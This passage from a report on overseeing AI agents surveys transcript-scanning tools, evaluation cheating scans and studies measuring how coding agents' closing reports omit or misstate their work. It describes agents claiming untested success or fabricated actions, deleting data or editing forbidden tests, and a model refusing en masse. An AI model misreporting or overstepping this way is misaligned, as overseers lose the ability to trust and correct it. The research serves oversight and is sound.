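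Readers need to know the counting rule to interpret a figure such as "12% of runs", because changing "three times" to "twice" in the rule might increase it considerably. Transluce now recommends a newer workflow, in which Docent drafts an analysis plan for the user to review and edit, but someone still has to decide what to count.

Docent can also cluster the matches. To find out whether problems in the environment explain an agent's failures, Transluce suggests selecting the failed runs, searching them for such problems, and clustering the results to see which are most common.

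When it launched Docent, Transluce described an analysis of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on the InterCode benchmark. Docent found that the agent was trying to use software packages that the test environment lacked. Installing them raised the share of tasks solved from 68.6% to 78%. The model is old, but the example is still useful because installing the packages directly tested whether their absence mattered.

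### Scanning a whole evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) combined several of these methods in a 2025 case study. Nine anonymised models had each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

Staff first read some of the failed attempts at ten tasks. They then measured the length and composition of all the transcripts, and used keyword searches and a judge model to look for behaviour they had noticed while reading.

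In the clearest finding, about 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had mostly entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It hadn't tried at least 30% of the time, so its score was a poor measure of what it could do.

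Other models gave up more gradually. On ten tasks that no model solved, B1, B2 and B3 called the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20–60% of their messages. Another model, A1, began one resignation with "My dearest friend" and described its "valiant and unrelenting efforts".

The judge model, GPT-4.1, read one message at a time and decided whether it contained a given statement. Staff had first tried giving it whole transcripts, but the results were less reliable. Scanning ten failed attempts by each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, though it might cost less because successful attempts are usually shorter. Staff spot-checked positive and negative results but didn't measure an error rate, and said a statistical check would be better.

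The results for model B5 are a good reason to use more than one method. The judge model found almost no refusals or resignations, but a keyword search found an explicit refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. Both results can be correct because the judge model's figure is a share of messages in selected tasks, while the keyword figures are shares of transcripts.

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same study, omits some of this detail. It reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and "another" triggered the developer's policy detector in 30%, but in the full study both figures appear to belong to B5. It also leaves out B4's much higher refusal rate, so its readers would probably underestimate the problem.

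The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scanned its evaluations for cheating, such as solving a task in a way its designers did not intend. According to *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three judge models reviewed each transcript. The judges received the agent's original score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric listing known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. The rubric also had an "other" category for unanticipated methods.

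For each suspected case, a judge model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI reported cases where the average score across three judges was at least 5. Scores of 9, 5 and 1 would count as a detection, while scores of 7, 6 and 1 would not, although two judges thought cheating fairly likely. An overseer who sees only the number of detections can't tell how many cases fell just below the cut-off. CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that tools of this kind helped it find and fix examples of cheating.

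### When one case becomes a general claim

A common failure in aggregate summaries is to present something from one source as typical of several. The best experimental evidence comes from ordinary documents and outdated models. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations. In one test, the models had to summarise only the points that the documents shared on a given topic.

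Belem and colleagues then manually examined the errors in summaries of two documents. For the news articles, between 59% and 67% of the errors were points that the two articles did not share. These are percentages of the errors, not of everything the models wrote, and each model made only 32 to 58 errors in the sample. Still, the models often failed at the central part of the task, even with only two articles to compare.

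When the documents didn't discuss the requested topic, GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%, instead of reporting that there was nothing to find. Anthropic's warning about questions that force an answer suggests that newer models still do this to some extent.

The closest evidence for agent logs is a single observation of invented differences between transcripts, from the Hugging Face investigation. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o at comparing two news articles, but comparing hundreds of long runs is much harder.

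An analyst can reduce the risk of overstating how common a behaviour is by having a judge model answer the same question about each run separately, then counting the answers with a program. If one of ten agents deleted a temporary folder, the count would be one out of ten. A model that read all ten summaries together might write that "the agents deleted temporary folders", which suggests the behaviour was common.

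### Opening the cited cases and a random sample

Sumers and colleagues describe how Anthropic's staff checked the reports on computer use. A reviewer first read the report on a user's overall activity. If they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, they opened the interactions it cited and then a random sample of the user's other interactions.

The cited interactions aren't enough to check a report, because the model chose them to support its conclusion. Suppose a report states that most of a user's 400 requests were advert clicks, and cites five. Those five would look the same whether the user had clicked adverts 390 times or five times. But if at least half of the requests were advert clicks, a random sample of 20 requests would contain two or fewer advert clicks at most about once in 5,000 tries. A reviewer who found so few should doubt the report. The reviewer might also find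 behaviour the report left out.

Sumers and colleagues say the reports were "highly reliable indicators" of how people used the system. Their raters judged most of the first-stage summaries accurate and complete. The researchers also compared the harm ratings in the reports with the reviewers' decisions, but did not publish the results.

This procedure checks only the users the system flagged. To find out whom it missed, someone must also check a random sample of the other users. Random sampling works poorly for rare behaviour, however. If one run in 1,000 contains a serious violation, a sample of 50 runs has only about a 5% chance of including one. An overseer worried about a particular rare event needs a scanner that looks for it in every run, as well as random checks to catch what the scanner misses.

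Readers also need to know which runs the analysis covered. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, showed four practitioners a dashboard that combined the findings from many audits of a shopping assistant. Besides a summary of failures, the practitioners wanted to know what the audits had covered and whether they could reproduce each failure after an attempted fix. A summary of agent runs might include a note that the model read 9,400 of 10,000 runs and skipped the rest because they were too long.

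People can approve work without checking it. In another part of the same study, 71 auditors used AI agents that flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The auditors often accepted the agents' work with little change.

### Privacy and access to the evidence

An aggregate summary and the summaries behind it can both reveal private information. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries of computer use as to the original interactions, and only its Safeguards team uses the system.

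Clio's results can be shared more widely because it tries to remove private information. Its prompts instruct the models to leave out identifying details, small clusters are dropped, and another model removes any cluster description that still contains private information. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results.

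In 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations, and METR's covered the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers saw titles, descriptions and counts, but not the conversations themselves.

Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. In two weeks they identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, dispute that such protections are sufficient. They ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and extracted private details from its summaries. Anthropic considers attacks of this general kind possible but too difficult to be worthwhile.

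In response to the Imperial College findings, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. This should improve privacy but will also hide more of the uncommon behaviour. Anthropic also removed or edited descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, which an outside overseer might particularly want to see.

The researchers couldn't open a cited case or a random sample, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations they could read (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories with Claude's users, who tend to use AI for different things. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the cluster descriptions misleading, which the Oxford researchers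 would have struggled to discover themselves.

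## Reports that agents write about their own work

Developers often accept an agent's work after reading only its final message. Researchers have compared thousands of these self-reports with the agents' logs, though almost all came from coding agents.

### Three measures on a ten-action log

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its last message to the user in each session. The data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents recorded. SWE-chat contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. A session is a whole conversation and may include several requests, so it can be longer than a single run.

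They sorted everything into six types of action: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising work (through task lists or sub-agents), and other. A model extracted the planned steps and the claims from the agent's prose. Fixed rules then matched each claim to at most one logged action, and a model did the matching where the rules failed.

The log below is an invented, longer version of the invoice run.

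| No. | Type | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | Open the invoice code |
| 2 | Read | Open the failing test |
| 3 | Execute | Run all tests: 1 fails |
| 4 | Write | Change the rounding in the invoice code |
| 5 | Execute | Run all tests: 1 fails |
| 6 | Read | Open the price list |
| 7 | Read | Search for other tests that use the same total |
| 8 | Write | Change the expected total in the test |
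| 9 | Execute | Run all tests: 48 pass |
| 10 | Execute | Delete a folder of sample invoices that has no backup |

Suppose the agent began by writing, "I'll read the invoice code, look up the tax office's rounding rule online, fix the code and run the tests," and ended by writing, "I looked up the tax office's rounding rule online and corrected the invoice total. All 48 tests pass."

Omission is the share of logged actions to which no claim refers:

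omission = 1 − (actions referred to ÷ all logged actions)

Of the three claims in the closing message, the correction matches action 4 in the log and the test result matches action 9, but the lookup matches no logged action. The message covers two of the ten logged actions, so omission is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

Recoverability estimates how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the message alone. A model reads the message and lists the types of action it implies, and a program compares the number of each type with the log:

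recoverability = 2 × correct entries ÷ (entries listed + logged actions)

This is the F1 score, a standard measure that penalises both wrong and missing entries. Here the model would list one network action, one write and one execute. Two of the three are correct, so recoverability is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 10), or 0.31.

The repair index shows whether the message resembles the plan more than it resembles the work. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of action types that occurs in the same order in two records, with gaps allowed:

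repair = LCS(message, plan) ÷ claims − LCS(message, log) ÷ claims

All three claims follow the order of the plan, which gives 3/3. Only the write and the execute occur in the log, which gives 2/3. The index is 1/3, and a positive value means the message is closer to the plan than to the log.

A more candid agent might have written that the rounding change did not help, that it edited the test, that the tests passed, and that it deleted the folder. The types would be write, write, execute, execute. Two of the four match the plan in order and all four match the log, so the index would be 2/4 − 4/4, or −0.5.

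Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use divergence to measure how far the work itself departed from the plan, calculated as 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ planned steps. The agent carried out three of its four planned steps in order, so divergence is 0.25.

### One action in eleven

Closing messages omitted an average of 90.6% of the logged actions in the 5,115 sessions for which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate omission. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message contained four claims.

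That average gives short and long sessions equal weight. The share is lower when counted across all tool calls. The messages contained 20,641 claims, so even if each had matched a different call, they would have covered less than 6% of the 355,942 calls.

Recoverability, an F1 score for how well a reader can infer the logged actions, averaged 0.202 across 5,289 sessions. F1 combines precision and recall, so this does not mean that readers recovered about a fifth of the log, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe it. The score also covers only types of action, so a reader who correctly infers that the agent ran a command still does not know which command.

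Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written. The researchers write in their abstract that omission did not depend on later correction, which is slightly too strong because the small difference was statistically significant. Still, thin messages seem to be normal and not a sign that a session went badly.

### Drift towards the plan

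Agents often departed from their plans, leaving an average of 27.7% of their stated steps undone. In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a closing message, the median repair index was exactly zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value, so closing messages did not generally resemble the plan more than the work.

However, the index rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Its median went from negative when agents followed their plans exactly to positive when they departed furthest from them. If the pattern is real, closing messages are most misleading about the course of the work when the work has changed most, and a developer who remembers the plan may be reassured because the message seems familiar.

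Part of the pattern follows from the definitions, though. If the log contains every planned step in order, whatever the message shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the repair index cannot be above zero. In general, the index cannot exceed divergence × planned steps ÷ claims, so it can be higher when divergence is greater. The invented example is at this limit, since 0.25 × 4 ÷ 3 is 1/3.

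Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost the same relationship after controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and message, but this does not remove the limit. The positive values at high divergence are better evidence, because the definitions allow them but do not require them. It is unclear how common the drift is, because the share of sessions with a positive index rose from 38.7% to 73.1% when the researchers used a different similarity formula, although they give good reasons for preferring the first one.

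The index compares the order of action types, so it also does not measure whether individual statements are true. The researchers draw no conclusion from it about an agent's intentions.

### Which omissions matter

One objection is that a summary has to leave things out. If an agent mentioned all 59 actions, its message would be as long as the log and nobody would read it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept this, and their figures support it more strongly than they acknowledge.

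Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve forms" would count as covering only one edit. A message with four claims about 59 actions therefore cannot have an omission score below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The median score was 0.949, so typical messages were close to the best score their length allowed. Recoverability has a similar limit. If a reader lists one correct action for each of four claims, the score is 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13.

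The study also compares only the last message with the log of the entire session. If an agent fixed three bugs in turn and reported the first two fixes in earlier replies, the measure would count those two as omitted unless the last message mentioned them again.

So the one-in-eleven figure mostly shows that closing messages are brief, and is little evidence of whether agents leave out what their users need to know. In the ten-action log, almost nobody would mind if the closing message left out the four reads, but a developer would very much want to know about the edited test and the deleted folder.

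The omission score does not distinguish between these. Suppose the agent had instead written, "I changed the expected total in the test, although you told me not to, and deleted the folder of sample invoices." This message also covers two of ten actions, so its omission score is again 0.8, but it is far more useful to an overseer.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the logged actions (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting the shared history of a codebase. They do not report how many of these the agents mentioned. Readers cannot infer this from the overall share of actions mentioned, because that share would differ by at most 0.3 percentage points whether the agents mentioned all of these commands or none.

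A better measure for oversight would calculate omission separately for consequential actions. In the invented log, those are actions 8 and 10, and the original message omits both. Deciding which actions are consequential takes judgement, since the test edit matters only because the user had forbidden it.

A false claim is a separate fault from an omission. If the agent removed its false claim about looking up the rounding rule, omission would stay at 0.8, because that claim never matched anything. The message would be more accurate but would still leave out the test edit.

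Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure unsupported claims too, but drew no conclusions from the result because the model that checked the claims often disagreed with a human coder. The cases they examined by hand are still informative:

| The agent's claim | What the log contained | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through the test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
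| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File edits and a status check, but no push to the shared copy | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspected earlier results, but none that created a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) | Unsupported |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posted the comment | Supported |

About a third of the claims in the messages were about outcomes, such as a fixed bug or passing tests. Developers most need to check these claims, but a list of actions often can't confirm them. For example, a log may show that the agent edited the code but not whether the edit fixed the bug.

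### Misreporting that developers objected to

One way to find false claims is to look for users who complained. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had published with a tool called SpecStory. A judge model looked for episodes where an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected or corrected it. The model then checked the candidates again and discarded almost half, mostly because the log did not support them. People reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and accepted 93% of those they reviewed.

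Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit constraint (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could have more than one label. In over a quarter of the cases of inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also broken a constraint, for example when it wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

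In one session, a developer asked an agent to check carefully whether a task was complete and working, so the agent's report was the entire product of the work. The agent replied that "10/10 tasks" were in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address, the software failed because a database column was missing.

The 22.58% is a share of the problems developers objected to, not of all reports. The data omit cases where a developer silently fixed the code, gave up, or never noticed the problem. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which probably affects self-reporting more than most other problems, because a false report makes the error harder to notice.

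Problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of them. This larger share does not mean that agents misreported more often. The increase in share was not statistically significant for code editors or command-line tools analysed separately. It may be partly because command-line sessions, which had a higher share of misreporting, became more common.

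Most episodes only wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust. The judge model classed the damage as hard to reverse in 11 of the 16,118 episodes, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Tang and colleagues warn that the low number does not prove agents are safe, since developers were often watching and stepped in. Among the problems that the conversation showed had been resolved, agents corrected only about 3% without being told. That figure is low partly because the method looked for problems that developers had raised.

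### Misreporting that agents admitted

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, because a complaint alone does not prove that the agent was wrong. They started from 1,221 examples that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, found the full reports in SWE-chat, and compared each disputed claim with the records.

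This left 395 claims. The researchers could not tell from the records what had happened in 56 of them, so they sorted the other 339 into four categories with eleven subtypes. Two of the researchers coded the claims independently. Their agreement beyond chance was fairly high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757.

They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. An unfaithful claim can therefore turn out to be true. If an agent tests only one component and then writes "the program will start normally", the claim is unfaithful even if the program does start.

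The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a claim can belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of 339 claims | What the agent gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | How complete the work is, the conditions it handles, or whether a partial check proves that it works | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again, but the search page still requested 100 results |
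| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A quantity, an action, or the result of a check | The agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The cause of a problem, or a rule about how software behaves | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without having isolated it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The source, object or version to which the evidence applies | The agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy, when the health check concerned an older version |

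In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables when the program started, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent re-examined its code and found that the code split the database instructions into chunks and discarded every chunk that began with a comment, which was all of them.

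The agent did make the edit in this case, so a check of which files it had changed would have matched its closing message. The error was in concluding from "I added the code" that "the tables will exist". In many of the other cases, too, the agent had done real work and passed real tests. A list of completed actions beside the message would not have been enough to reveal the problem, because the overseer also has to know what those actions established.

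How often each category occurs is less certain than the categories themselves. The study included a case only if a user noticed the error, challenged it, and got the agent to agree. Overstated success is easy to notice because the user tries the software and it fails. A false claim that the agent had run the tests would often go unnoticed if the software worked. The 69.3% is therefore a share of admitted errors with adequate records, and the share among all errors could be quite different.

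The cases also show that removing doubtful claims does not always improve a report. One agent reported that it had updated seven places in a program with a tooltip, a short explanation that appears when the user points at something. One of the seven, a chart button, had only part of the supporting code. Deleting the whole statement would remove the error, but the developer would also lose the accurate account of the other six updates. A good correction would keep those six and flag the button.

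Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluation that rewards agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. They suggest comparing three messages about the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it faithfully, and one that hedges too much. All three should receive the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. Nobody has yet shown that training on such scores would make agents report more accurately.

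### A random sample of reports

Yang and colleagues couldn't tell from admitted errors how common misreporting is, so they drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one work report from each where they could. They removed reports that were outside the scope of the study or could not be resolved, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another checked the labels.

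They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

This 37% is the best available figure for how often a coding agent's report contains something the log does not support, and it is high. One unsupported claim was enough to count a whole report, so the figure does not mean that 37% of what agents write is wrong. The 409 reports that the researchers later used to test FaithDetector, their automated checker, averaged about six claims with a clear verdict. The unsupported claims ranged in seriousness from a miscounted list to a fix that had never reached users.

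Yang and colleagues say the figure describes only their sample, not all of SWE-chat. Because they chose one report per session, a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session. Some claims could not be judged because records were missing, so any unfaithful claims among them were not counted. The second researcher checked the existing labels instead of labelling from scratch, so some of the first researcher's mistakes may remain.

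A rough comparison suggests that users miss or ignore many of these claims. Tang and colleagues' percentage implies about 3,600 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting in 20,574 sessions, so developers objected to an inaccurate self-report in at most 18% of sessions. In the random sample, which included one report from each session, about twice that share of reports were unfaithful. The two studies used different definitions and partly different sessions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

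The three studies also overlap too much to count as independent confirmation. All three used SWE-chat, which supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions, and Yang and colleagues took their first cases from Tang and colleagues' labels. The people whose sessions are in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs and work on public code. About 83% of the sessions used one product, Claude Code. Tang and colleagues date their SWE-chat sessions to January through April 2026, so later models may report more or less accurately. None of the studies can show how accurately an agent reports on booking travel, answering customers or running a laboratory.

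### The cost of putting a report right

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the admitted cases from the faulty report to the last step that dealt with it. On average, this took 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent and tool time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. A tenth of the 286 cases took over 32 minutes.

These times leave out the gaps before each user message, when the user may have been reading, testing the software or working out what had gone wrong. The total time the user spent could therefore be much higher.

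But some of the recorded work would have been necessary even after an honest report. In one case, an agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project. The user noticed that the original pull request still showed conflicts, and the agent eventually found the right copy and sent them there. An accurate report would have prevented the user's confusion, but someone would still have had to send the changes to the right copy.

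Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Broken software probably accounts for part of the difference here too.

### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Some interfaces also show a summary of the model's reasoning, the text it generates while working towards an answer. This reasoning may include doubts about a fix, so an overseer might use the summary to check the closing message, but often can't read the original reasoning.

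Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, says that the visible reasoning is always a summary written by a different model, and that no setting returns the full text. On Claude Opus 5.5 and many other recent models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for ChatGPT and its developer interface. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that a summariser model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. Users are not shown the full text because it may contain harmful material or reveal instructions that the developer wanted to keep private. People who run OpenAI's gpt-oss models themselves can read the full reasoning.

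These are sensible reasons, but a summary that filters content for safety is not necessarily a good record for an audit.

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but gives no measurements. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) makes the only direct comparison. It reports that on a small set of mathematics problems, the summaries were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning, and one covered only closing remarks about the answer's format. This is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, and long agent runs may be harder to summarise than mathematics problems.

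The usefulness of such summaries also depends on the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Algaba et al., 2026) tested whether reasoning summaries and fuller traces helped readers predict if an answer was correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's capability and how much of the original prompt the reader could see.

The same limits affect any run summary that quotes an agent's reasoning, because the quoted passage may already be another model's summary. In SWE-chat, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found recorded reasoning in only 670 sessions, or 11.5%. Its median length was 40 characters, which they consider consistent with summarised text. For most of those sessions, a reader of the public logs could not use the reasoning to learn why an agent reported a test it had never run.

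## Choosing the word: from a count to "some", "most" or "rarely"

Once a scanner or a person has labelled every run, the writer of an aggregate summary has to put the count into words. For example, an invented log contains 2,000 runs of a coding agent. In 1,240 of them (62%), the agent ran the tests before it reported success, and in the other 760 it did not.

The writer could print "62%", but summaries often use a quantifier instead, a word or phrase for how many or how often. These are all defensible descriptions of the same 2,000 runs: "the agent tested its work in most runs", "the agent usually tested its work", "the agent skipped the tests in some runs" and "the agent often skipped the tests". A manager would probably relax after reading the first two and worry after reading the last.

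### "Most" as more than half

Generalised quantifier theory, the standard account in linguistics, treats a quantifier as a test on two numbers, the total number of runs and the number that have the property. *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* (Emerson, 2020) lists the tests for four words.

| Word | True when the agent tested its work in | Verdict for 1,240 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
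| No | 0 runs | False |
| Some | At least 1 run | True |
| Most | More than half of the runs | True |
| Every | All runs | False |

Anyone with the count can check these verdicts, but the words carry little information. "Most" is true of any count from 1,001 to 2,000 runs, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that does something in just over half its runs from one that does it in nearly all of them. "Some" is true of any count from one upwards, so "some runs without tests" could describe one run or 760.

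The theory also has no fixed threshold for "many" and "few". As Emerson notes, it requires "many" to be a large share, but it doesn't specify how large. *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) adds that the threshold depends on context, including how often people expect the event to happen. If the agent was told to test every time, 760 runs without tests count as many. "Usually" and "rarely" are vague in the same way.

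### Truth by degrees

Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, allows a sentence to be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In 1982, Ronald Yager used it to describe databases too large for anyone to read, in sentences such as "most employees earn a low salary". A year later, Zadeh published a way to calculate how true such sentences are, and Janusz Kacprzyk and his colleagues developed the method for practical use, including on web server logs.

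Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2014), in *Linguistic Summaries of Time Series*, give the formula. For a sentence of the form "Q of the runs are S", where Q is a quantifier and S is a property, it is:

truth = μ_Q( [μ_S(run 1) + μ_S(run 2) + … + μ_S(run n)] ÷ n )

A membership function, written μ, gives the degree to which something fits a word. μ_S scores each run from 0 to 1 for the property S, and the average of these scores is the share of runs that are S. μ_Q then converts this share into the degree to which the quantifier Q fits.

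A common definition of "most" has two cut-offs:

- a share of 30% or less scores 0
- a share *x* between 30% and 80% scores 2*x* − 0.6
- a share of 80% or more scores 1

In the invented log, S means that the agent ran the tests before it reported success. It did so in 1,240 runs, which score 1. The other 760 score 0, so the average is 0.62. The degree of truth of "the agent tested its work in most runs" is therefore 2 × 0.62 − 0.6 = 0.64.

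The 0.64 measures how well the word "most" suits the count, which is certain. It is not the probability that the sentence is true. The opposite sentence, "the agent skipped the tests in most runs", has a share of 38% and a truth of 0.16, so both sentences are true to some degree, whereas in the logical reading they could never both be true. The graded reading also has no jump at half, since the score is 0.4 for 1,000 runs and 0.401 for 1,001.

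The formula works for properties that are a matter of degree. If S meant "well tested", a run in which the agent tried half the tests might score 0.5. But averaging such scores can hide how they are distributed across runs. If all 2,000 runs scored 0.8, the average would be 0.8 and "most runs are well tested" would be completely true, although no run was fully well tested. The result would be the same if 1,600 runs scored 1 and 400 scored 0.

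Díaz-Hermida and Vidal (2018), in *Fuzzy quantification for linguistic data analysis and data mining*, describe several alternatives. For each possible pass mark, one method finds the share of runs that reach it and applies "most" to that share, then averages the results. When every run scores 0.8, all runs pass at marks up to 0.8 and none pass above it, so the truth is 0.8 instead of 1. With 1,600 runs at 1 and 400 at 0, the truth stays at 1.

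In *Characterizing Quantifier Fuzzification Mechanisms*, Diaz-Hermida, Pereira-Fariña and colleagues (2016) cite a proof that no method can have every property researchers have proposed as desirable, and they advise choosing one to suit the application. An analyst who gives each run a plain yes or no mostly avoids this choice, because the methods then apply the same function to the same share of runs.

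### Sentences about part of the log

Many useful sentences describe only some of the runs, such as "most of the recent runs are tested". Kacprzyk and Zadrożny handle these with a qualifier, R, which also has a membership function:

truth = μ_Q( sum of the smaller of μ_R and μ_S for each run ÷ sum of μ_R )

Suppose there are only four runs. Today's and yesterday's count as fully recent and score 1, last week's scores 0.5, and last month's scores 0. The agent tested its work in every run except yesterday's. The numerator is 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 and the denominator is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5, so the share is 0.6. With the same definition of "most", the truth value is also 0.6.

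A sentence about part of the log can be completely true but cover very few of the log's entries. Kacprzyk and Wilbik (2009), in *Linguistic summaries of time series*, therefore calculate a degree of focus, which is the average of μ_R over the whole dataset. They suggest discarding sentences whose qualifier covers only, say, 5% of the data, because these aren't representative.

The 5% rule is sensible for the investment funds in that study, but risky for oversight. If the agent deleted files in 60 of the 2,000 runs and made no backup in 54 of those, "in most of the runs with deletions, the agent made no backup" has a truth of 1 and a focus of 3%. The rule would discard the sentence an overseer most needs. Clio's minimum cluster size can also leave out rare behaviour.

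### How the cut-offs choose the sentence

Kacprzyk and Zadrożny offer the 30% and 80% cut-offs as an example, not as a measurement of how people speak. Other definitions are possible. For example, Díaz-Hermida and Vidal give "most" a score of 0 for proportions up to 70%, rising along a curve to 1 at 90% and above.

To see what follows from this, give "most" a competitor. Let "about half" score 1 between 45% and 55%, and fall in a straight line to 0 at 30% and 70%. At 62% it scores 0.53. A program that picks the higher score would then write different sentences about the same log:

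| "Most" scores 0 up to | "Most" scores 1 from | "Most" at 62% | "About half" at 62% | Sentence chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.53 | "Most runs" |
| 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.53 | "About half of the runs" |
| 30% | 95% | 0.49 | 0.53 | "About half of the runs" |
| 70% | 90% | 0 | 0.53 | "About half of the runs" |
| 50% | Just above 50% | 1 | 0.53 | "Most runs" |

Moving either cut-off alone is enough to change the word, and the log contains no evidence about which row is right. A company that preferred "most" could choose a defensible definition that produces it. Analysts can guard against this by fixing the definitions before they see the count, as they would the rules for labelling a run.

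"Rarely" needs a differently shaped function. Kacprzyk and Wilbik require a quantifier's function to start at 0, end at 1 and never fall as the share rises. "Rarely" breaks all three conditions because it fits less well as something becomes more common. A writer could define a separate function for it, for example one that stays at 1 up to a share of 5%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 15%. In the earlier example, the agent edited a test in 12 of 400 runs, or 3%, so "rarely" would score 1. At a rate of 12%, it would score 0.3.

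### When several sentences are true

Truth alone is a bad guide to which sentence to print, because weak words are the easiest to defend but the least useful to the reader. If "some" means "at least one", it scores 1 for the invented log, while "most" scores 0.64. A program that always chose the word with the highest truth score would write "some" for every share above zero, except perhaps where a stronger word also scored 1.

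Researchers have proposed other criteria to balance against truth, including the degree of imprecision, which Kacprzyk and Wilbik calculate as the share of possible values that a word fits to any degree. "At least one" fits nearly 100% of them, the common definition of "most" fits 70%, and the stricter one fits 30%. They first discard sentences with low truth or low focus, then use imprecision and two related measures to choose among the rest. They acknowledge that this procedure does not guarantee the best choice. Someone still has to decide how much truth to give up for a more informative word.

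The choice is harder when a program must also decide what to write about. Dijkman and Wilbik (2017), in *Linguistic summarization of event logs*, applied the method to logs of business processes, which, like agent logs, record sequences of steps. The program had to search about 10¹⁹ possible statements. It produced, for example, a statement that "most cases" with a certain sequence of steps took a long time. The summaries were 80–97% shorter than those from the researchers' earlier method.

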